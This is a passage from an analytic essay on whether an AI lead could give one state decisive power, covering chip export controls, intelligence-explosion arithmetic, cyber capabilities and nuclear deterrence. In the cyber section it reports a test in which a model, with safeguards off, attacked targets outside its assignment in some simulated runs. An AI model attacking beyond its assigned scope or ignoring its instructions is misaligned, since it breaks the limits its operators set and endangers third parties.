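edge: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

commerce and politics: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

They add up to 0.55, and dividing each by that total gives about 16%, 51% and 33%. With the controls alone, a decisive advantage would have been the most likely belief, at 47%, so the sales change the estimate a great deal.

Chip sales to China are much weaker evidence of what officials believe if they were meant to keep China dependent, since even a government that expected a decisive advantage might then sell. If the probability that such a government would sell rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a decisive advantage is again the most likely belief. But keeping China dependent should also appeal to officials who expect only an edge, and if their probability of selling rises from 0.4 to 0.6, an edge becomes the most likely belief again.

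| Evidence | Decisive | Edge | Commerce and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls alone | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Controls and sales | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| Dependence makes sales likelier for believers in a decisive advantage | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| It also makes them likelier for believers in an edge | 38% | 44% | 19% |

The assumption of independence is doubtful. A government has to ban something before it can charge for exceptions, so one that saw controls as something to bargain with would be especially likely to do both. If the probability of sales after controls is 0.9 for such a government, and the other numbers keep their original values, the probability of the commerce and politics explanation rises from 33% to 42%, close to the 44% for the edge explanation.

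A bigger problem is that Biden's officials imposed most of the controls, while Trump's sold the exceptions. Judging Trump's government by the sales alone would give 9%, 36% and 55%, but that would be unfair because it also kept the ban on Nvidia's newer and better Blackwell chips and tried to close the rental route. Still, the 51% for an edge may partly come from averaging a government that expected more from AI with one that expected less.

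### Buchanan and Triolo

The best evidence that a strong belief lay behind the original controls comes from Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. He co-wrote *The Bitter Struggle*, a book whose subtitle refers to superintelligence, superpowers and "the Fate of the World". In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he explains why Washington restricted China's access to chips, and argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. This plan makes most sense if extremely powerful AI is coming and it matters enormously who builds it first. That belief would also explain why Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead and why the AI Diffusion Rule covered most of the world.

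But someone can want time to make AI safe without expecting the winner to dominate everyone else. Buchanan was also only one adviser, and he published the book after leaving office. Former officials tend to describe their decisions as having had a grander purpose than they did at the time.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, criticizes the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He agrees that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage has taken hold in Washington, but argues that nobody has thought it through. In his account, researchers first proposed restricting computing power to stop anyone from misusing AI. Officials who were already looking for "choke points" in China's supply chains then applied the idea to China specifically. He says they feared that China would use AGI to gain advantages, but never specified what those advantages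 were.

If Triolo is right, the controls show where the United States had leverage but are much weaker evidence of what its officials expected from AI. He complains that officials did not consider the consequences of the controls, whose cost to the chip industry he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Had they knowingly imposed such a loss, they would have to have expected something very large in return, which would support Buchanan's side. But a loss they did not foresee is not evidence of how much they expected to gain from AI.

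He also doubts the military justification. He says the Chinese companies that build the best models are civilian, and that no government would let its armed forces send sensitive data to rented computers abroad. He probably underestimates how easily an army can adopt a model that a civilian company trained elsewhere. But if he is right about the data, the November 2026 rule will mostly affect companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and its practical aim must be to slow Chinese AI in general. That would mean American officials expect more from AI than the military dangers listed in their rule, though not so much that they refuse to consider licences for these companies.

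## How could a lead in AI become decisive?

Triolo complains that American officials never worked out what a lead in AI would let one country do to the others. Some philosophers, AI researchers and defence analysts have tried to. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, so AI improves faster.
2. Whoever gets to this point first pulls further ahead of everyone else.
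3. The leader turns its better AI into weapons, power over computer networks or industrial output.
4. Its rivals cannot respond in time.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and thought they were independent should give the conclusion only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. But very fast progress in AI would make the other three premises more likely, so their estimate should be somewhat higher.

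Bostrom made the general argument in *Superintelligence*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, applied it to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of online essays published in June 2024. His boldest claims are in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes as the essence of the case for racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts much of the argument but holds that any state would be making a mistake to act on it. (Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI.) Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, is more cautious. His testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd and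 treats a decisive weapon as one possibility among several.

| Premise | Bostrom | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues | Mitre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Defends it: a system that helps to improve itself may improve quickly | Defends it with estimates of how many AI researchers a company could run | Treat a tenfold speed-up as a serious possibility | Calls the pace uncertain |
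| The leader pulls away | Defends it if the speed-up is short compared with the lead | Defends it for leads of months to a few years | See the danger, but doubt that a state can count on a large lead | Does not argue for it |
| Better AI becomes power | Defends it for superintelligence | Defends it with the Gulf War and automated factories | Defend it, for conflicts below the nuclear level and possibly above | Considers both sudden weapons and slower shifts |
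| Rivals cannot respond in time | Defends it if the leader can stop competing projects | Defends it, even against nuclear powers | Reject it: rivals would act before the leader had finished | Leaves it open |

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this set of beliefs the "dominance doctrine". They point out that it also assumes the winner can keep control of its own superintelligence. People who doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence can accept the premises about speed and still expect the winner to lose along with everyone else.

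### Could AI speed up AI research?

The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that was better than people at all such work would therefore be better at designing its successor, which could design a better one still. Bostrom expressed a system's rate of improvement as the skilled effort going into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, which is how hard it is to improve further. Once the system supplies most of that effort, each improvement increases the effort, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

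In another chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were making AI about three times more efficient every year, or 100,000 times over a decade. A leading company had a few hundred researchers, and he expected its computers soon to be able to run the equivalent of 100 million. He assumed this would speed up research only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year, a jump he compared to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also thought AI could automate AI research well before most other jobs, because the research needs no robots or wet laboratories.

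The objection Aschenbrenner considers most important is that researchers need computing power for their experiments, and the 100 million automated researchers would have no more of it than the few hundred people they replaced. He replied that they would waste much less, because they could find errors before running an experiment, try ideas on small models first, and skip tests whose results they could predict. Colleagues told him that avoiding mistakes and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

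His friend James Bradbury countered that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. The comparison is imperfect because academics lack the companies' private code as well as their chips, but it suggests that adding researchers achieves little without adding computing power.

Even if chips were not a constraint, good ideas might run out. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has examined an explosion that needs no new chips because AI keeps finding better software for the existing ones (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*). A simple model shows what this would take. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient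 runs twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, this is 0.79, so each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress explodes until it hits some physical limit. If *r* is 0.7, it is 1.35, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The dividing line is *r* = 1. Full automation is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, because the returns to research also have to stay high.

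Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But expertise in building AI does not make someone an expert on the growth of technology in general, and the respondents were predicting something nobody has seen.

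### What the developers found in 2026

By 2026 there was some direct evidence of AI contributing to AI development. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though under human supervision. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

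These shares sound larger than their effect on speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the speed, and 90% of it to reach Aschenbrenner's factor of ten. These estimates assume that 26% of the work takes 26% of the time and that the tasks have to be done one after another. Aschenbrenner accepts that the work left to people limits the speedup. He expected the last parts of a researcher's job to be the hardest to automate, but thought this would delay the explosion by only a couple of years.

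Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold speed-up in its progress and did not find one. That result is more credible than its 26% figure for how much Claude was leading, because an AI company gains from impressive figures and Anthropic used its own models to make that rating. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI was feeding back into AI research, but not yet strongly enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

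The first premise is only partly true so far. AI does a quickly growing share of AI research, but the work humans still do limits the pace. That could change abruptly. In the simple calculation, raising AI's share of the work from 50% to 60% increases the speed of research from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the speed from 5 to 10 times. A country that waited for a clear doubling in speed before worrying might have little time left.

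### What is a six-month lead worth?

Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. To see what that means, one needs a measure of progress, and a common one comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half of the time. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a country that is six months ahead has models that can handle tasks

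2^(6/4) = 2.8

times as long as its rival's. If the rival's best model could do a 16-hour task, the leader's could do one of about 45 hours. That is the difference between two days' work and more than a week's, which is a real edge but nothing like mastery.

If the leader automated AI research and its progress became ten times faster, it would make 60 months, or five years, of progress at today's pace in the six months before its rival reached the same point. The evidence from 2026 falls well short of a tenfold speedup.

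| Lead | Leader's task length at today's pace | Progress the lead holds at ten times the pace | Leader's task length at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times the rival's | 10 months | 5.7 times the rival's |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.5 years | About 180 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 5 years | About 33,000 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 10 years | About 1 billion times |

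The last column should not be taken literally, since nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far, and a model that can do longer tasks does not give an army proportionally more power. But the table shows why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about a lead of a few months. As AI development speeds up, more progress happens in the same number of months.

The gap can also stop growing once the rival automates its own research. If the rival does so six months after the leader and also speeds up tenfold, it stays five years' worth of progress behind but falls no further. Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine as holding that any gap could only widen once AI runs its own research, but the gap keeps widening only if progress itself keeps accelerating, as in the model with *r* above 1. Otherwise the leader has a large but fixed advantage and has to decide what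 to do with it.

Bostrom's argument depends on the same comparison between the lead and the speed-up. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If AI took decades to go from human level to superintelligence, several projects would reach superintelligence at about the same time. If it took days, there would almost certainly be one winner. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible. A single winner might establish what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its position.

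Aschenbrenner's often-quoted claim that "mere months" could be decisive applies only to a rapid intelligence explosion, when months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it. Elsewhere in the same chapter he writes of a lead of one, two or three years. He would therefore not consider a six-month lead enough if progress continued at its present rate.

A project might also widen its lead without an intelligence explosion by keeping its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo (2019), an AI forecaster, used a toy model to show how one project might get between 0.3 and 3 years ahead. In the model, each project can use all published innovations plus its own private ones. For example, ten laboratories might each make ten innovations a year, with nine publishing everything and the tenth publishing nothing. The nine can each use 90 new innovations a year, while the tenth can use 100.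 After three years the tenth has 300, which the others take another four months to reach, and after nine years it is a year ahead, even though the others together discover nine times as much. Secrecy works less well if the others start hiding their discoveries from it too.

Several AI abilities also tend to improve together. Pruet and colleagues note that if this continues, the first group to reach one important threshold will be the first to reach many. They add that many groups are not far behind the leaders. Anthropic had predicted a wider gap in a pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, which said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Rivals can also copy a leader's work, and armies may be slow to use it, so even a growing lead in the laboratory might not last or have much effect outside it.

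### From better AI to power over other states

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technical lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops as the American-led coalition. But the coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, which he describes as a lead of 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He argues that if superintelligence fitted decades of military research into a few years, a state that had it could defeat any other as easily.

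The Gulf War example doesn't fully support Aschenbrenner's argument. The ground war was short partly because the coalition had already bombed Iraq for more than five weeks. Saddam Hussein also remained in power for another twelve years, because the coalition did not want the burden of conquering Iraq. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could destroy even a nuclear rival's forces before they could be used. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this claim in a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

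New weapons would have to come from faster science. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the technology would reach a level otherwise expected in 2130, about fifty years after the US Navy's newest class of missile submarines is due to retire. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI might even slow science down by making such good predictions from a wrong theory that researchers keep the theory longer.

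A small lead in AI might still give one side a large military advantage by improving its planning. Some plans contain traps, in which a tempting move turns out badly only several moves later. If a trap closes on the eighth move, a commander whose AI looks seven moves ahead will walk into it, while one whose AI looks eight moves ahead can avoid it or set it. Pruet and colleagues use this idea to explain why more computing power could suddenly give one side options that the other cannot see.

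The industrial route is easier to calculate. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robots, and thinks the leader's economy could grow by tens of per cent a year. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be about ten times the size of the second after ten years. It could then build more drones and missile interceptors than any rival could destroy. The industrial route therefore makes the third premise more believable but the fourth much less so, because nobody could hide that many factories, and rivals would have years to copy the robots, form alliances or attack.

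A cyberattack could be faster. Mitre lists five problems that AGI could cause for national security, and the first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. Even a completely successful strike would not be decisive in Bostrom's sense, because the enemy could still retaliate with missiles. Mitre says such a weapon could disrupt the military balance in important regions, which could be a very large advantage without being decisive.

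The second problem Mitre describes is a systemic shift, in which AI changes what wins wars and so favours some states over others. It might become easier to find forces than to hide them, or large numbers of cheap weapons might beat small numbers of accurate ones. Armies might do better with more centralised command, or with less. The state that adapted best would gain most. Mitre says that in military history, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it, so that state may not be the one that built AGI first. The other three problems are amateurs who learn to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act outside human control, and instability caused by the pursuit of AGI itself.

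Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish *subnuclear dominance*, in which a state has the upper hand in conflicts short of nuclear war, from a *strategic monopoly*, in which nobody can resist it. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison needs care, because Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

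They agree with Aschenbrenner that automated research could compress a decade of progress into a year, and that the result might be a monopoly. But they think a bid for that monopoly would fail because other states would sabotage the project before it was finished. Those states would see a threat to their survival whether the bid succeeded or its makers lost control of the AI. They also doubt that the leader would be far enough ahead. As a guest on Lawfare's podcast about the strategy put it, "We can't assume that one will have a substantial lead over the other."

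Rivals can act in time only if they know what is happening, and the fourth premise is strongest on this point. An atomic bomb programme needs large factories and eventually a test, but an AI might make an important discovery without any change visible from outside the data centre. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, a method for communicating securely without first sharing a secret key, which British intelligence discovered and kept quiet for years. But except for software, the leader would still have to build the weapons and equip an army with them, which is much harder to hide than an idea.

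If any one premise fails, the country that comes second is much better off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if the winner gains no decisive advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the other states could at least resist the winner together and might later catch up.

### The jump in cyber capabilities

Software is the one area where a better model can become a better weapon almost immediately, and AI capabilities there jumped in 2026. Part of that jump was Claude Mythos Preview, the model for finding software flaws that Anthropic withheld in April. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May that progress on its cyber tasks had outpaced the earlier trend.

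OpenAI's models advanced just as quickly. In February the company treated one of them as having "High" cyber capabilities for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. The AI Security Institute then tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. It completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

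That is more than a fourfold increase from one model to another. A model could also attack more often because it is more willing to ignore its instructions, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. A state would not want that willingness in a weapon, since a weapon that chooses its own targets is dangerous to its owner. The tests also took place in simulations, and a network that an army defends, monitors and partly disconnects from the internet would be harder to break into.

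Even so, this is the best current example of what Mitre fears. Abilities that matter to every military improved greatly within months, with little warning to outsiders. If one government had secretly had exclusive access to Mythos in April, it might have collected many flaws in its rivals' systems before anyone else knew such a model was possible.

Events turned out less favourable to a single winner. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, it gave every other government a reason to start looking for flaws in its own systems. Within five months, OpenAI had a model that it considered critically dangerous. Anthropic was therefore alone for only a short period, although both companies are American, so this does not show how far behind China was. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws, and each repair removes a weapon the attacker could have used. A state that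 wanted to turn such a lead into a decisive advantage would have to strike during those few months and disable nearly everything its rivals could use to hit back, using a weapon it had never tried on them.

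## Would advanced AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A state that tried to use a lead in AI to dominate the world would eventually have to confront a rival with nuclear weapons, which nine states have. A state has a *secure second strike* if its nuclear force could survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. As long as the country in second place has one, the leader can't force it to submit without suffering losses that hardly any government would accept. The leader therefore lacks a decisive strategic advantage, however good its AI or its army. To gain one, it would need either the ability to carry out a *disarming first strike*, which destroys all or nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them, or a defence that stops whatever the opponent launches.

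The fullest case that AI will provide neither is James Fearon's chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", published in September 2025 in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. His main example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and it has kept them despite America's enormous advantage in tanks, money and warheads.

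Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. AI that made the United States ten times richer would make it stronger, but no more willing to risk losing Los Angeles.

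### How reliable would an attack have to be?

Suppose a rival has 100 warheads, and the attacker has the same chance, *p*, of stopping each one, either on the ground or in flight. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through is

*p*^100.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none of 100 gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
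| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker facing 100 warheads would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each one to have an even chance of escaping unharmed. China has more than 600 warheads, and against 600, even a 99.9% chance of stopping each one gives only a 55% chance of stopping them all.

A first strike and missile defences can together stop far more warheads than either could alone. If the strike destroyed 95% of the warheads and the defences stopped 95% of the rest, only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, would get through. The chance of stopping all 100 warheads would then be 78%.

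The assumption of independence matters, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. For any given average failure rate, this clustering makes a perfect result more likely but an imperfect one much worse. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker that missed one fully loaded submarine, and whose defences stopped 95% of incoming warheads, should expect ten nuclear explosions on its own territory.

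### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. To find them all, an attacker might use AI to combine faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones would then have to follow every submarine until the attack.

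In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) doubts that better algorithms can make up for such poor data. A detector sensitive enough to notice a very quiet submarine also gives more false alarms, and a defender can add to the confusion with jamming and decoys. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", seas near their own coasts that they can guard with aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Stefanick therefore expects the technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks they will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

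Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reached a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that, of the proposed methods, only using AI to process the sounds picked up by passive sonar would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

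These forecasts are less reassuring if AI fits decades of research into a few years, although seawater would still block radar. The Cold War also gives some reason for caution. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, but it left Soviet leaders with less security than they needed, and they took years to improve it.

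Chinese defence engineers at a helicopter research institute made a much bolder claim in August 2025, that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of surviving to about 5%, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. The claim was about a naval battle, which is a much easier problem than finding every missile submarine in an ocean. But even if the 5% figure applied to missile submarines, a country with ten of them at sea would have a 40% chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

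AI looks more useful against the trucks that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles. Intelligence agencies already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a model to recognise the launchers. If AI narrowed each truck's location to a small enough area, the attacker could bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons without knowing exactly where the truck was.

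The defender has cheap ways to make this harder. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive faster, and move the real launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis it could shoot down some of the satellites. Most of these measures don't require good AI, so a country that fell behind in AI would not automatically lose its deterrent.

In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that no computer could solve the attacker's problem. According to Fearon's summary, Geist uses theoretical computer science to show that combining data from so many sensors is *intractable*, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even the best possible computer could not finish it. Geist also expects defenders to use AI for deception. In her review, Karadeniz (2025) singles out his idea of "fog-of-war machines" as one of the book's most inventive.

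Winter-Levy was not sure he would go as far as Geist on intractability. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. But a disarming strike needs an almost perfect answer, so approximations would help less than usual. Geist's argument about deception is more convincing because it requires only that the defender can keep adding false targets, which armies have done for centuries.

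### Building a near-perfect missile defence

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could predict the warheads' paths, help separate them from decoys, and perhaps help design lighter interceptors. But much of the data for recognising decoys would come from watching a rival's missile tests, which the rival could falsify.

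The attacker's missiles and decoys have also been much cheaper than the defender's interceptors. Winter-Levy cited an American proposal that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could reverse this cost advantage. He imagines a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the country leading in AI could afford to build more interceptors than its rival had missiles. It could put tens of thousands of them in orbit, along with large numbers of radar satellites to look for submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. He adds that very accurate weapons with small warheads might cut the deaths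 from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral taboo against ordering one.

Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI made all of this free but left production costs unchanged, the companies would still spend 31% to 51% of what they do now. Their products would be two to three times cheaper, but his interceptor has to become ten times cheaper just to match the price of the missile. Pimpale expects AI to reduce production costs too, since parts such as the instruments for orienting satellites are expensive mainly because of design and testing. That is plausible, but a rival would get the same savings once its own AI was good enough. Sanchez's findings also count against the idea that satellites could find submarines,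 and Pimpale says that underwater drones would be needed to track them.

Even perfect missile defences would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into the United States, and suggests that a desperate government could do the same with small nuclear devices. It could also hide weapons on the seabed. He doubts that AI would detect every such attempt.

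### Disabling the command system

The attacker could also block the order to fire instead of destroying the weapons. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect launches, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help disable such a system, though he finds the danger very hard to assess. Hacking is the area where AI improved most visibly in 2026, and nobody outside a few governments knows how many flaws the command systems contain.

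A successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation, because engineers would start to repair the damage and the weapons would still exist. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons before communications returned. It would also have to plant its software in advance, and if the other side found the software, that state might conclude that an attack was about to begin. States can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, keep several independent systems, and use AI to look for flaws in them. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have.

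Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, which the commander opens only if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to set off retaliation if its leaders were killed. These arrangements make an attack on the command system less attractive but increase the risk of accidental war. Horowitz (2026) thinks states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

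### Would anyone trust a strike that nobody had tested?

Fearon's main argument applies to all of these methods. A disarming strike happens once, and thousands of uncertain steps have to go right at nearly the same time. Operators of an air traffic system, which is also complicated, learn from millions of flights, but nobody can practise destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. AI could run better simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about secret systems, and it would be hard to tell whether their forecasts were accurate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, asked whether a president would believe an AI system if its output gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon as certain.

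The attacker could test some parts of the plan without fighting. A navy that had secretly followed every enemy submarine for a year, for example, would have good evidence that it could find them. A president might also trust a superintelligence that had been right about many other hard questions. But neither would show how the enemy's forces would behave in a war, when they might use tactics and radio frequencies they had kept in reserve. Fearon has therefore shown that a cautious leader would not attempt the strike, but not that the strike would fail. He thinks a reckless attempt is unlikely but does not rule it out.

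The usual reply is that a superintelligence might do things that people can't imagine. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice, in which case we would be poor judges of what it can't do. Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which players make up the rules as they go along. If a government disconnects its nuclear command system from every network, for example, someone can always suppose that the AI will brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems of a world with such an AI. He also says that it wouldn't make sense to race for such powers, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

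He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could *not* do, and suggests several limits. It could not break the laws of physics. It could not know in advance which plan of attack a general would choose by privately tossing a coin, and commanders could use the same method to decide where submarines and trucks go next. It could not predict exactly how a complicated event such as a war would turn out, because it would never have enough information. It would also need people to turn its designs into factories, weapons and trained units, and those people would have conflicting interests and keep some of their knowledge to themselves.

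The last of these limits would weaken if robots did most of the work, but the others seem solid. Still, they don't fully rebut the reply. Fearon's objection that an imagined power makes policy hard to discuss isn't evidence that the power is impossible. A superintelligence might therefore still overcome deterrence, but there is no known method by which it could.

Winter-Levy says the threat to deterrence depends on whether AI improves a state's weapons and intelligence faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have years to respond. But if one country suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals it already collected, the others might not know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state would probably need a very large lead to undermine deterrence, and that an AI only one step better than its rival's might not be enough.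 Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect armies to take much longer to change their plans and procedures than a laboratory takes to improve a model, but they accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion.

### What could a leader do without a perfect strike?

A country that leads in AI might not need to destroy every enemy weapon, but nuclear strategists disagree about how much destroying most of them would help. Many academics think it would hardly matter, because even if only 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons survived, they would still devastate the United States. American governments have long pursued *damage limitation* because they believe that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI allowed the United States to reduce a retaliation from 300 warheads to five, American threats would become more believable, and a rival might back down in a dispute where it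 would otherwise have stood firm.

This reply to Fearon holds, but it supports an edge rather than a decisive advantage. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States, which had many times more warheads. Moscow withdrew its missiles from Cuba, but Washington promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. American superiority may have helped win a good bargain, but it did not let Washington dictate terms. A state facing conquest would have much more reason to take risks than the Soviet Union had over Cuba.

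A country leading in AI might also try to dominate without a war, through economic power or by turning a rival's population against its government. Fearon doubts that either would work. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't force it to do much. Fearon thinks the idea that AI could persuade huge majorities of anything is fanciful. He expects AI-made propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful, which would weaken a country without giving anyone else control of it. He worries more about this, and about small groups using AI to make biological weapons, than about one great power disarming another.

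Fearon is probably right that economic pressure can't force a nuclear state to surrender. But a threat of nuclear war is also a poor defence against slow decline. If the leading country's companies took over a rival's export markets and the rival's allies changed sides one by one, there might never be a point at which launching missiles made sense. Tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking apart in 1991. The United States did not gain control of Russia as a result, so even that collapse fell short of domination in Bostrom's sense. Still, a rival with a secure second strike could lose nearly all of its influence abroad. North Korea had little influence to lose, so the argument that economic power could get around deterrence is stronger than Fearon's example suggests.

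The more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons have the least protection. Fearon expects AI to help armies take or defend territory from non-nuclear opponents, as drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, although he guesses that it will favour defenders once both sides have it. Some of these countries, such as Japan and Germany, have an American promise of protection, but it is worth much less if the United States is the country that wants to dominate them, or if it no longer dares to risk its own cities for theirs. A country that led in AI could conceivably dominate most of the world's countries even if it could not dominate Russia or China. But Japan and several others have the skills to build nuclear weapons within a few years, so the leading country would have to act before they did, and without provoking other nuclear powers into defending its targets.

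## Can an AI lead be kept and turned into power?

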